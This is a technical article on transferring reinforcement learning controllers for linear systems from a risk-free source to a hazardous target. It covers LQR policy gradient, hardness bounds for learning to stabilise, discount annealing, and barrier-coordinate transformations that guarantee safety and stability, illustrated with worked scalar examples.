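# Moving a reinforcement learning controller from a risk-free to a hazardous setting: safety and stability guarantees for linear systems

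## The problem: a linear system, a safe set and a controller trained elsewhere

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into inputs, such as a steering angle or a motor's torque, so that the machine settles where its operators want it. Engineers usually derive the rule from equations that describe the machine. Reinforcement learning (RL) finds it by trial and error. A program applies inputs, records how well they worked, and adjusts the rule to do better. RL algorithms guarantee a good controller only in the long run, and on a hazardous machine the controllers they try before then may break the machine or harm what is near it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, gave this danger as the main reason RL was rarely used on physical machines outside universities.

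A controller can learn by trial and error on a *source system*, where mistakes are harmless, before engineers move it to the *target system*, the hazardous machine on which it has to work. The problem is what they can prove about the controller before switching it on there. Linear systems are the natural setting for this question because they allow exact calculation and many machines behave almost linearly near their working point.

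### State, input and stability

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes its future. For a cart on a rail these are its position and its velocity. The input u is the list of numbers that the controller chooses. In a linear system the rate of change of the state is a fixed linear function of both:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the state moves when nobody touches the controls, and B describes how the input pushes it. Where a computer reads the state at regular ticks, the model gives the next state instead:

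x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

(A and B are different matrices in the two forms, even for the same machine.)

The simplest controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K, called the gain, so that u = Kx. Substituting this into the first model gives the *closed loop*, dx/dt = (A + BK)x. Whether the state returns to zero depends only on the eigenvalues of A + BK, which set how fast the system's natural motions grow or die away. In continuous time, every eigenvalue must have a negative real part (Gießler, Thömmes and Hohmann, 2026, *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR*). In discrete time, every eigenvalue must be smaller than 1 in absolute value (Li and Xie, 2026, *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*). A gain that meets this condition is called a *stabilising controller*. Many researchers set u = −Kx and write A − BK, which only flips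 the sign of K.

The smallest useful example has one state and one input:

dx/dt = x + u

Here A and B both equal 1. With no input the state doubles every 0.69 time units. With u = kx it follows x(0)e^((1+k)t), so k stabilises this scalar plant whenever k is below −1, and otherwise does not. ("Plant" is the control engineer's word for the thing under control.)

### The LQR, and learning it by trial

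Many gains stabilise, and the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the cheapest of them. The designer picks two weighting matrices, Q and R, and the cost of a run is

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

from time zero onwards. The first term charges for being away from zero, the second for effort. If A and B are available, no learning is necessary. Under mild conditions the algebraic Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

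has one suitable solution P, and the best gain is K = −R⁻¹BᵀP. For the scalar plant with Q = R = 1 the equation shrinks to 2P − P² + 1 = 0, so P = 1 + √2 and the best k is about −2.414.

RL is used when A and B are unknown. The LQR is then a convenient test because the learned controller can be compared with the known optimal one. Song, Gros and Iannelli (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression*, call it a canonical benchmark.

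*Policy gradient* methods ("policy" is the RL term for a controller) adjust the gains in the direction that lowers the cost. Take the scalar plant, starting from x = 1. A run has a cost of 2.56 with k = −1.9 and 2.46 with k = −2.1, so the cost falls as k becomes more negative, with a slope of about 0.51. Lowering k from −2 by half that slope gives k = −2.255, where a run has a cost of 2.42, compared with the best possible 2.41. The program computes this step from the two measured costs, without using A or B.

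Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, did the same with matrices. Their algorithm adds a small random matrix to K, runs the system for a set number of steps and records the cost. After many repetitions, it weights each random matrix by the resulting cost and averages the results to estimate the slope. The cost is not a convex function of K, so it was not obvious that following the slope would lead to the best gain. Two gains can each have a finite cost while the gain halfway between them has an infinite one. But the LQR has a property called gradient domination, which means that the gap between a gain's cost and the best cost is at most a constant times the squared slope. The slope is therefore zero only at the optimum, provided that the starting states vary in every direction, and Fazel and colleagues proved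 that the algorithm converges there.

They had to assume that the first gain already stabilises the system, because an unstable closed loop has infinite cost and there is no slope to follow. This assumption matters a good deal for hazardous machines, and Li and Xie still make it. Li and Xie show that a version of the method that updates K after only a few steps of the system comes within ε of the best cost after a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε. With high probability, every gain along the way also stabilises the system.

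*Actor-critic* methods update a critic and an actor together. The critic estimates the cost of applying input u in state x and following the current gain from then on, and the actor uses that estimate to improve the gain. For the LQR, Chen, Duan and Zhao (2025) explain in *Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic under Continuous State-Action Space* that the critic's function is quadratic in state and input, up to a constant. It can therefore be represented by one symmetric matrix, two blocks of which give the direction in which to change K. The program also adds random noise to every input to encourage exploration, which is harmless on a simulated plant but deliberately pushes a real one in a random direction.

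Policy iteration is a related method that takes larger steps. It fully computes the value of the current gain, then uses that value to calculate the next gain. On the scalar plant, starting from k = −2, it goes to −2.5, then −2.4167, then −2.4142, which is correct to four decimals. If the first gain stabilises the plant, so do all the later ones. The textbook version uses A and B, but Gießler and colleagues describe one that uses recorded data instead. Over a short interval, the drop in value equals the cost incurred, after a correction for any input the operator added. Each interval gives one linear equation, and enough intervals determine both the value and the next gain. *Data-Driven Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) is an attempt to remove the value from that calculation, so that there are fewer unknowns to fit.

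### The safe set

The LQR cost does not represent hard limits on the state. It is only slightly higher at a state of 1.1 than at 0.9, even if crossing 1 is dangerous. Engineers therefore specify a *safe set* separately, as the states where some function h(x) is zero or positive. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes stability as driving the state to a point and safety as never leaving a set. Formally, safety is *forward invariance*, which means that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it forever. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats "safe" and "forward invariant" as synonyms.

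There is a test for this, which Nagumo found in the 1940s. One need only look at the boundary, where h = 0, and check that h is not decreasing at any point of it. (The gradient of h must not vanish there.)

Stability does not imply safety. For example, a cart on a rail has position p and velocity v, with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, and there are buffers at p = 1 and p = −1. The controller u = −p − 2v makes the closed loop stable, with both eigenvalues at −1. But if the cart starts at p = 0.8, inside the safe set, with v = 1.2, its position follows (0.8 + 2t)e^(−t), which exceeds 1 by t = 0.6, so the cart hits the buffer.

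| Time | Position | Velocity | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | −3.20 |
| 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.59 | −2.18 |
| 0.60 | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| 1.10 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3.00 | 0.34 | −0.24 | 0.14 |

Without the buffer, the cart would go out to 1.10 and return to zero as predicted, but it hits the buffer at time 0.23. A steady braking input of −3.6 would have stopped it in time, but this controller starts at −3.2 and brakes less as the cart slows. The controller u = −p − 6v is also stable but brakes harder, and from the same start the cart turns back at about 0.95.

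However, no controller can make the whole strip between the buffers forward invariant. At p = 1 with any outward velocity, the position increases whatever the input is, so Nagumo's test fails. A smaller set that excludes fast approaches to the buffers can be invariant. For u = −p − 2v, one such set is the ellipse p² + (p + v)² ≤ 1. It fits between the buffers, and the left-hand side decreases over time, so a cart that starts inside the ellipse never leaves it. At the starting state in the table, the left-hand side is 4.64, so that state is far outside the ellipse.

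The safe set for the scalar plant is |x| < 1, so reaching the boundary counts as a failure. With no input, a state of 0.5 reaches the boundary after 0.69 time units. At x = 1 only an input of −1 or lower stops the state going further, and at x = −1 only an input of 1 or higher. The scalar plant behaves more simply than the cart because any stabilising linear gain steadily shrinks the distance from zero and is therefore also safe. If the scalar plant leaves its safe set, the cause is the trials made during learning, a weak actuator, an outside push or wrong estimates of A and B, rather than the finished gain.

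### What "risk-free" can mean

Researchers use the phrase, or near equivalents, for quite different arrangements, and a guarantee for one does not carry over to the others.

The source may be the same plant without its constraint. Removing the buffers from the rail, or driving the car on an empty airfield, leaves A and B unchanged. Such a source can exist purely as equations, so nobody has to build it. *Revived transformation-based transfer learning safety control* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2025) uses a source closest to this kind. It links source and target by a diffeomorphism, a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, so the relation between the two systems is exact. But training the cart's controller without buffers does not teach it to avoid them. The controller might arrive at u = −p − 2v, for example, so something has to change at transfer.

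A simulator is risk-free in another way. It can include the buffers, and the program can crash into them any number of times. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe such a controlled environment, either a simulation or a laboratory, where violations do no real harm. However, the simulator's A and B will be slightly wrong because its friction or mass will be a little off. According to Zubia and colleagues, earlier guarantees relied on the safety-related dynamics staying the same after the move, and in most practical applications they do not.

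The source may also be a real machine that resembles the target but can do no harm, such as a small, slow robot used in place of a large one. How close the resemblance has to be must then be measured. *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots* (2020) estimates similarity from simple experiments on each robot and uses the result to choose which robot's experience to transfer. *Transfer Learning for LQR Control* (2025) uses recorded responses from source systems with different dynamics to shorten the experiments on the target. This saves data, but the paper leaves the effect of the differences in dynamics on the closed loop, among other questions, to future work.

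### Safe afterwards, or safe throughout

"Safe reinforcement learning" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the finished controller keeps the state in the safe set, or that the state stays there at every step of learning, including the early steps, when the program has little data. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) criticises earlier model-free methods because they offered only approximate safety, and only after enough learning. That would be adequate for a video game, but it gives almost no protection to a machine that can destroy itself on the third trial.

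Training the controller elsewhere keeps the target system safe during training, because the target is not running while the controller learns. A laboratory at the Harbin Institute of Technology presents this as a more important benefit of its transfer method than safety after learning. The transferred controller must then be safe from its first run on the target. *A Transfer Learning Method for Safety Control of Linear Systems* (2026) contains a theorem that if the original controller stabilises the source, the transferred one stabilises the target and keeps it safe, under conditions that guarantee such a controller exists.

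The separation holds only if learning stops at the transfer. In the scheme of Zubia and colleagues, a second controller, the student, continues to learn on the target. The controller from the source acts as a guide and takes over when a safety cost appears. Safety during training is then a concern again, because the student trains on the hazardous machine.

### Four approaches

Zhang and colleagues revive an exact change of coordinates that turns a stabilising controller for the source into a safe one for the target. It is related to the barrier transformation, which stretches the safe set until its boundary lies at infinity. Others accept that source and target differ and bound the mismatch. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, uses a limit on the one-step error to derive a lower bound on the probability of staying safe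 over a finite time. A third approach, domain randomization, trains one controller on many simulated variants with randomly drawn parameters and relies on the real machine falling within the range they cover. The last approach has no source system. The algorithm learns on the target under constraints and performs worse because of its caution. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) gives such an algorithm for a one-dimensional LQR, which is safe with high probability.

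## Why trial and error can fail on a hazardous linear system

A program that learns on the target system has to apply inputs before anyone knows their effects. On some linear systems, every informative input could also take the state out of the safe set. Even a system with one state and one unknown sign can have this problem.

### One unknown sign

The system is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + bu(t)

with the safe set |x| ≤ 1. The number b is either +1 or −1, and the program does not know which. A motor whose two wires may have been swapped poses the same puzzle, since a given voltage could turn the shaft either way.

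Suppose the state starts at 0.4. With no input, it would double to 0.8. An input of 0.1 takes it to 0.9 if b is +1 and to 0.7 if b is −1. Both values are safe, and the program can infer b from the result. It can then apply u = −2bx, which brings the state to zero in one step.

From 0.5 the same idea fails. Any nonzero input takes the state to 1 + |u| for one of the two signs of b, which is outside the safe set. A zero input takes it to exactly 1, which is still safe, but gives no information about b. At 1 the next state is 2 + bu, so the program needs an input of −1 or lower if b is +1, and of 1 or higher if b is −1, and no input meets both conditions. From above 0.5, doubling alone takes the state out of the safe set, and any nonzero input takes it further out for one of the signs. The program can guess and be right half the time. More computing power would not help, because the measurements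 contain no information about b until a nonzero input has acted.

An engineer who knows b can avoid this problem with the controller u = −bx, which holds the state wherever it is and uses inputs no larger than 1 in size inside the safe set. Not knowing the sign of b therefore rules out half of the safe set as a starting point.

Noise further shrinks the range of starting states that allow a safe probe. If disturbances of up to 0.1 also act at every step, a probe must be larger than 0.1 to determine the sign with certainty, and it must leave another 0.1 of room before the boundary. The starting state must then be less than 0.4 from zero.

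Stability alone is much easier to achieve here. From 0.5, a probe of 0.1 takes the state to 1.1 or 0.9, and in either case the next input can bring it back to zero. The price of learning is an excursion of 0.1 beyond the boundary. (The program does have to choose its gain after the probe, since Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026), in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization*, proved that no linear controller, even one with memory, stabilises both signs.)

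### How far the state can grow

Larger systems take longer to learn, and the state of an unstable system can grow in the meantime. With n state dimensions, A has n² unknown entries. Each step gives n equations for them, so the program needs about n steps to determine A. If the state doubles at every step, it grows by a factor of about 2^n in that time, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions. Starting closer to zero helps very little, because even a state that starts at 0.001 is outside a safe set of radius 1 after ten doublings.

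Chen and Hazan (2020) proved in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* that no algorithm can avoid growth of this kind in the worst case. They considered a single run, with no resets and no simulator. Their system, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), has no noise and a separate input for each dimension of the state. It would be easy to control if A were known, because setting u(t) = −Ax(t) would bring the state to zero in one step.

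The difficulty comes from choosing the entries of A at random. At any point in the run, the program has data on A's effect only in the directions of earlier states and inputs. Part of each new state depends on entries of A that have had no effect so far, so the program cannot choose an input to cancel it. Chen and Hazan showed that, with high probability, the squared length of this part at least doubles at every step for the first n/8 steps. For n = 400, this means that for any algorithm there is a system on which the state grows by a factor of more than 20 million by the 50th step, with a probability of at least 98%. The algorithm's *regret*, the extra cost it incurs over a whole run compared with a controller that knew the system from the start, is therefore exponential in n.

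Chen and Hazan also gave an algorithm that comes close to this bound. It sends a pulse through one input at a time and makes each pulse large enough for its effect to far exceed everything left over from before. The pulses grow exponentially, so no real actuator could deliver them for long. Whether smaller pulses would work is an open question.

The random systems in the proof are extreme because they are unstable in almost every direction. By the circular law, a standard result on random matrices, about 39 in 40 of their eigenvalues lie outside the unit circle when n is large. But Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025) point out in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* that large unstable systems often have only a few unstable directions. The rest of the state decays without control.

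Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, used this to reduce the growth from the order of 2^n to 2^O(k log n), where k is the number of unstable dimensions. (The O hides constant factors.) For a fixed k, that is only a power of n. Their algorithm never learns the whole of A. It works in four stages:

1. It applies no input for a while and records the states. The unstable part of the state grows and the stable part shrinks, so the recorded states soon lie almost entirely in the unstable directions. If the two eigenvalues of a system are 2 and 0.5, for example, a state that starts with equal parts of each has 1,024 times as much of the unstable part after five steps. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the recorded states, then picks out the k unstable ones.
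2. It projects the recorded states onto those k directions and fits a k × k matrix that predicts each projected state from the one before.
3. It sends a pulse through each input in turn, scaled to the current size of the state, and waits a few steps. The difference between where the state lands and where the fitted matrix alone would have put it gives the effect of that input.
4. It designs a controller for the small k-dimensional model and applies it to the full system.

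The last stage works because the stable part needs no control, provided that the controller does not disturb it too much. The proof requires A to have distinct eigenvalues, none of them on the unit circle. The product of the largest eigenvalue and the largest stable one must be below 1 in absolute value, and the algorithm must be given k or an upper bound on it. The bound also contains a term that depends on how close together the unstable eigenvalues are, which adds a factor of 2^O(k²) in the worst case. In a simulation with 128 dimensions, four of them unstable, the algorithm stabilised the system in far fewer steps than that of Chen and Hazan, which must run for at least 128 steps before it can start to control the system.

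The first stage is the problem for a hazardous machine, because it applies no control to an unstable system until the state has moved far enough to show which way it is going. The theorem limits that distance, but the limit does not depend on where the safe set ends, and it may still be much too large for a machine with one unstable direction.

These results also assume that the program starts with no stabilising controller. Many machines already have one, perhaps a crude one tuned by hand. With it running, the state does not grow exponentially while the program learns, so the argument about doubling no longer applies. Algorithms that learn safely on the machine itself generally start from prior knowledge of this kind.

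### How many samples it can take

A system can be very slow to learn even if its state does not grow exponentially. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) asked how many samples, or steps of recorded data, any algorithm needs before it can output a stabilising gain with high probability. They ruled out exponential growth by excluding systems with eigenvalues outside the unit circle. Their result depends instead on the system being *underactuated*, meaning that it has fewer inputs than states.

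Their proof uses a chain of n states with one input at the far end:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + αμx₂(t) + w(t)

x₂(t+1) = μx₃(t), and so on down the chain

xₙ(t+1) = μu(t)

Here μ is a number between 0 and 1, w is random noise with variance 1, and α is either +1 or −1. Without any input, the first state has no tendency to grow or shrink, but the noise makes it wander without limit. An input u must pass through the whole chain to control the first state, and each link multiplies it by μ, so it arrives as αμⁿu.

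The sign of α is again unknown, but now the input acts through a chain of weak links. For the closed loop to be stable, the gain on the first state must be negative if α is +1 and positive if α is −1. The program has to find the sign of α, and its only evidence is a signal of size μⁿ in noise of size 1. With μ = 0.5 and ten states, an input of 1 shrinks to less than 0.001 by the end of the chain.

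Averaging many samples brings out a weak signal, but the number needed rises with the inverse square of its size. Tsiamis and colleagues proved that, for a class of systems that includes such chains, N samples can be enough only if

Nσ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2n−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ))

where σ² is the limit on the mean squared input and δ is the accepted probability of failure. For μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 243 samples for five states, 249,000 for ten and 255 million for fifteen. Stronger inputs reduce the number, since inputs ten times as large need a hundredth of the samples, but strong inputs are what an engineer wants to avoid on a machine that could do damage.

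The *controllability index* sets the exponent in the general theorem. It is the number of steps an input needs to influence every state. In the chain, the index equals n. When every state has its own input, it is 1, and learning is easy by this measure. Tsiamis and colleagues also proved an upper bound that is at most exponential in the index, so having many states does not make learning exponentially hard unless the chain is also long. Both bounds assume a minimum link strength. Without one, the required number of samples is unbounded, because for any fixed amount of data, a link can be too weak for its sign to be detected.

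In the proof, noise enters only the first state, so the rest of the chain is disturbed unusually little. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, had already shown that estimating A takes only a polynomial number of samples when noise or inputs excite every state directly. Stabilisation can remain hard even with noise in every state. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, added such noise to a similar chain and still obtained an exponential lower bound, because some systems very similar to the chain need different gains. In their simulations, only one number in B was unknown and simple least squares could estimate it, but the run length needed for 90% of 200 trials to end with a stabilising gain still rose exponentially with n.

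These lower bounds are consistent with the method of Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, even though the chain of Zeng, Liu and colleagues has only one unstable dimension. The bound of 2^O(k log n) treats several properties of the system as constants, including the size of the gain, but Zeng and colleagues observed that the gains which stabilise their chain grow exponentially with n. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2025) later extended the idea to systems whose full state the program cannot measure. It uses many short runs, each starting from zero, and the number of samples again depends on k and on such constants. Restarting prevents the state from growing over a long run, but somebody has to bring the machine back to zero each time.

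All of these lower bounds describe the worst system in a class, so a particular crane or aircraft may not need millions of samples. Tsiamis and colleagues left the question open for links with μ of 1 or more. The bounds do rule out a guarantee that covers every linear system of a given size, so anyone who wants a guarantee for learning on the target has to know something about it beforehand, such as that its inputs reach the unstable states directly.

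### Why policy gradient needs a stabilising start

On an unstable target, policy gradient also has to start from a gain that already stabilises the system. Take the scalar system above with b = +1, start it at x = 1 and let Q = R = 1. With u = kx the state is multiplied by 2 + k at each step, and the cost of the whole run is

J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (2 + k)²)

as long as k lies between −3 and −1. Outside that range, and so at k = 0, the cost is infinite. Inside it, the cost rises steeply towards the edge: it is 4.3 at k = −1.5, 11.6 at −1.1 and about 102 at −1.01.

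Fazel and colleagues explain that the cost is not smooth at the edge of the range of stabilising gains, so the usual proofs for gradient methods do not apply directly, and the program has to keep its updates to the gain small. Its random changes to the gain can also push a barely stabilising gain out of that range. Stopping each run early would make every cost finite but would not make the trials safe, because with k = 0 the state grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten steps.

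Fazel and colleagues left open how a policy gradient method could find its own stabilising start. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, solved this with a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. The cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t:

J_γ(K) = Σ γ^t (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

This has the same effect as damping the system. If x̃(t) stands for γ^(t/2)x(t), then the discounted cost of x is the ordinary cost of x̃, and x̃ follows

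x̃(t+1) = √γ (A + BK) x̃(t)

So discounting by γ is equivalent to replacing A and B with √γA and √γB. If γ is below 1/ρ(A)², where ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, the damped system is stable without any control, and K = 0 is a valid starting point. For the scalar system, γ must be below 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues call their procedure *discount annealing*. It starts with a small γ and K = 0, and runs policy gradient until the gain is nearly optimal for the damped system. It then raises γ until the discounted cost of the current gain is between 2.5 and 8 times its previous value, and runs policy gradient again from that gain. The cost is still finite at the new γ, so its gradient is always defined. The procedure repeats these steps until γ reaches 1, where the system is no longer damped.

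On the scalar system, starting at γ = 0.2 and finding the exact optimum each time, the rounds could go as follows:

| γ | Best gain at this γ | Factor per step, damped system | Factor per step, real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.618 | 0.618 | 1.382 |
| 0.4 | −1.133 | 0.548 | 0.867 |
| 1 | −1.618 | 0.382 | 0.382 |

With the first gain, the real system still grows by 38% a step, but the damped system stays stable at γ = 0.4. The next gain stabilises the real system as well. The first step goes in the right direction even though the sign of b is unknown, because at k = 0 and γ = 0.2 the slope of the cost is 20 if b is +1 and −20 if b is −1.

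A single round with a fixed γ is not enough in general. Perdomo and colleagues gave a system with two states, one of which doubles at each step. For any cost matrices and any γ small enough to make the discounted system stable without control, there is a matrix B for which the best discounted gain leaves the real system unstable. They also proved that repeated rounds always produce a stabilising gain, after a number of rounds polynomial in the optimal cost. This bound is very loose. It allows about 33,000 rounds for the scalar system, which needs only three in the table.

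Toso, Ye and Anderson combined discounting with the separation of unstable directions. They report that earlier discount methods need a number of samples proportional to n²m, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of states and m the number of inputs. Their method first estimates the unstable part of the system and then runs the discounting rounds only on that part, which replaces n² with k², where k is the number of unstable directions. With 100 states and five unstable directions, this reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 400, not counting those needed to estimate the unstable part. They use the *left* unstable directions, which are those of the transpose of A. The stable part then has no effect on the unstable part, so a gain that stabilises the unstable part also stabilises the full system.

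*Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) extends discounting to controllers that receive only some measurements of the state. For these controllers, gradient domination generally fails and the set of stabilising gains can consist of separate pieces, but the algorithm still finds a stabilising gain if one exists. It does not need A and B, but it needs upper limits on ρ(A), to choose the first γ, and on the size of the system's matrices. A similar scheme in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) finds a single gain that stabilises many sampled systems, if such a gain exists.

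Discounting does not make the trials safe on the target, because the program only multiplies the recorded costs by γ^t while the machine itself runs undamped. Estimating the discounted cost of k = 0 at γ = 0.2 to within 1% takes 21 terms, and by the last one a state that began at 1 has passed one million. Perdomo and colleagues therefore assume a simulator, which must have the correct sign of b. If b is −1 on the target, the final gain of −1.618 multiplies the state by 3.618 at every step, which is worse than no control.

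## Training without the constraint and then changing coordinates

The source system has the same A and B as the target but no safe set. A controller trained on it has to change before it runs on the target, because nothing in its training kept the state within limits. In three papers, Quanqi Zhang, Chengwei Wu and colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology have developed a way to make that change.

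Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out the framework in *Safety reinforcement learning control via transfer learning* and proved that the transferred controller is stable and safe on the dangerous system. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues explained the geometry behind the proof, showing that the map from source to target, which they call the revived transformation, links the two systems' states, the velocities at those states and the resulting motions over time. *A Transfer Learning Method for Safety Control of Linear Systems* applies the method to linear systems and also limits the size of the transferred controller's inputs.

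The theorem for linear systems requires training only to produce a controller that stabilises the source. The controller need not be optimal, and any algorithm can be used to find it. If A and B are known, an engineer can compute the eigenvalues of A + BK after training and discard a non-stabilising gain before anything runs on the target.

### From source states to target states

The geometric terms in the 2025 paper have standard meanings, and for linear systems they lead to a short argument. Let z and v be the state and input of the source, and x and u those of the target:

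dz/dt = Az + Bv

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

The program has trained v = Kz, so the source follows dz/dt = (A + BK)z.

The map x = Φ(z) between the states must be a diffeomorphism from the whole source space onto the interior of the safe set, with Φ(0) = 0. Each source state then corresponds to exactly one state inside the safe set, and vice versa. If the safe set is bounded, Φ cannot be linear, because scaling z up would scale x by the same factor and eventually take it outside the set. The transferred controller is therefore generally nonlinear, even though both systems are linear.

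The link between velocities comes from the chain rule. If z moves with velocity dz/dt, its partner moves with velocity DΦ(z) dz/dt, where DΦ(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of Φ. For the target to keep up with the source, its input has to solve

Ax + Bu = DΦ(z)(A + BK)z, with z = Φ⁻¹(x)

This equation defines the transferred controller. At each moment, the controller measures x, converts it to z, computes how fast z would move under the trained gain, and applies the input that gives x the matching velocity. The source does not have to run, but the controller needs the target's A to subtract the target's own motion, Ax, and the target's B to calculate the effect of its inputs.

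If the velocities match at every state, two trajectories that start as partners remain partners, so x(t) = Φ(z(t)). The 2025 paper expresses this link through *one-parameter groups*. Let φₜ be the rule that sends each source state to the state it reaches after time t. Running the system for 2 time units and then for 3 is the same as running it for 5, and rules that combine in this way form a one-parameter group. The rule φₜ multiplies the source state by the matrix exponential of (A + BK)t. The matching rule on the target is ΦφₜΦ⁻¹, which converts x to a source state, runs the source for time t, and converts the result back.

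Safety follows because every value of Φ lies in the safe set, however large z(t) becomes. This holds even if the gain is not stabilising. The state of an unstable linear system grows exponentially but is finite at every finite time, so the corresponding target state may approach the boundary but never reaches it. Stability depends on training, because x(t) goes to zero if z(t) does. Near zero, the target state also converges at the trained rate, since the target's closed loop there has the same eigenvalues as A + BK.

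### The barrier transformation

Engineers at Oklahoma State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratories have published a map of this type in full. Their barrier transformation is a relative of the revived transformation, not the same construction, and they use it differently. Mahmud, Abudia and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Controller for Output Feedback Linear Systems using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from dx/dt = Ax + Bu and require each state variable to stay between a lower limit α, which is negative, and an upper limit β, which is positive. They replace each variable x by

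z = log( β(α − x) / (α(β − x)) )

At x = 0 the fraction is 1, so z is 0. As x rises towards β the denominator shrinks to nothing and z goes to infinity, and as x falls towards α the numerator does the same and z goes to minus infinity. The inverse is

x = αβ(eᶻ − 1) / (αeᶻ − β)

With limits of −1 and 1, the two formulas reduce to z = 2 artanh(x) and x = tanh(z/2). States of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 then have barrier coordinates of 1.10, 2.94 and 5.29.

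To find the dynamics in the new coordinates, one multiplies the velocity of each variable by the local stretch, which is

T = dz/dx = (β − α) / ((x − α)(β − x))

so that dz/dt = T(Ax + Bu), row by row. For the scalar plant dx/dt = x + u, with limits of −1 and 1, this gives

dz/dt = sinh z + (1 + cosh z)u

The plant is linear in x but far from linear in z. At z = 5.29, its own outward drift is about 99, while a linear system with the same behaviour near zero would have a drift of 5.29.

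A lemma in the same paper connects the two descriptions. If the barrier coordinate z(t) exists for all time under some feedback, a property called *completeness*, then the original system with the same inputs also has a trajectory for all time, and its state is the inverse transformation applied to z(t). Since the inverse only produces values between the limits, the state never leaves the box. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues, 2020) gives the full proof. By the chain rule, the inverse transformation of z(t) satisfies the original differential equation, which has only one solution from a given start inside the box, so it must be the original system's trajectory. According to Mahmud and colleagues, earlier papers on the transformation had proved stability in the new coordinates without checking what it implied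 for the original system.

The completeness condition can fail. Mahmud and colleagues give the example dx/dt = x + x²u with limits of −0.5 and 0.5 and the feedback u = −x. Every nonzero trajectory goes to 1 or −1, so one that starts within the limits must cross one of them. Starting from 0.1, the state reaches 0.5 after about 1.75 time units, at which point the barrier coordinate becomes infinite and the lemma no longer applies. The scalar plant with no input also reaches its boundary in finite time, so its z becomes infinite too. A change of coordinates therefore does not make a system safe by itself, because the controller still has to keep z finite.

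Mahmud and colleagues keep the target's own input u, rewrite the target in barrier coordinates, and learn a controller for the resulting nonlinear system while the target is running, without a separate source. In the Harbin work, the program learns on a different system, and the controller changes at the transfer.

### A transferred controller for the scalar plant

The barrier map can also serve as Φ in a transfer. The following construction illustrates the geometry and is not a controller from the Harbin papers. The source is dz/dt = z + v, a copy of the scalar plant with no limits, and the program has trained v = −kz, which stabilises it for any k above 1. The map is x = tanh(z/2), whose derivative is ½(1 − x²). The target therefore has to satisfy

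x + u = ½(1 − x²)(1 − k)z

and substituting z = 2 artanh(x) gives

u = −x − (k − 1)(1 − x²)artanh(x)

The first term cancels the plant's own tendency to grow, and the second pulls the state towards zero. For k above 1 the controller is stable and safe from any start between −1 and 1. With k = 2 it behaves as follows:

| State x | Source state z | Input u | Rate of change of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.199 | −0.099 |
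| 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.912 | −0.412 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | −1.180 | −0.280 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | −1.043 | −0.053 |
| 0.999 | 7.60 | −1.007 | −0.008 |

The source state z shrinks by the same factor in every time unit, but the target state x hardly moves near the boundary, because a large change in z there produces a very small change in x. Starting from 0.99, the target state is still at 0.75 after one time unit, while the linear controller u = −2x would have brought it down to 0.36.

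That linear controller is also safe on the scalar plant, as any stabilising linear gain is, so the transfer has no benefit here and makes the response slower. The transferred controller is also suboptimal on the target. With the source's best gain for Q = R = 1, k = 2.414, the quadratic cost in x and u on the target is 0.606 for a run from 0.5, against 0.604 for the best linear gain. From 0.99 the costs are 3.07 and 2.37. A cost that is quadratic on the source penalises states near the boundary very heavily, which may be undesirable on the target. Mahmud and colleagues note the same difficulty for costs in barrier coordinates. Their remedy is to write the physically meaningful cost in x and convert it, but the converted cost is no longer quadratic, so the training problem would no longer be an LQR.

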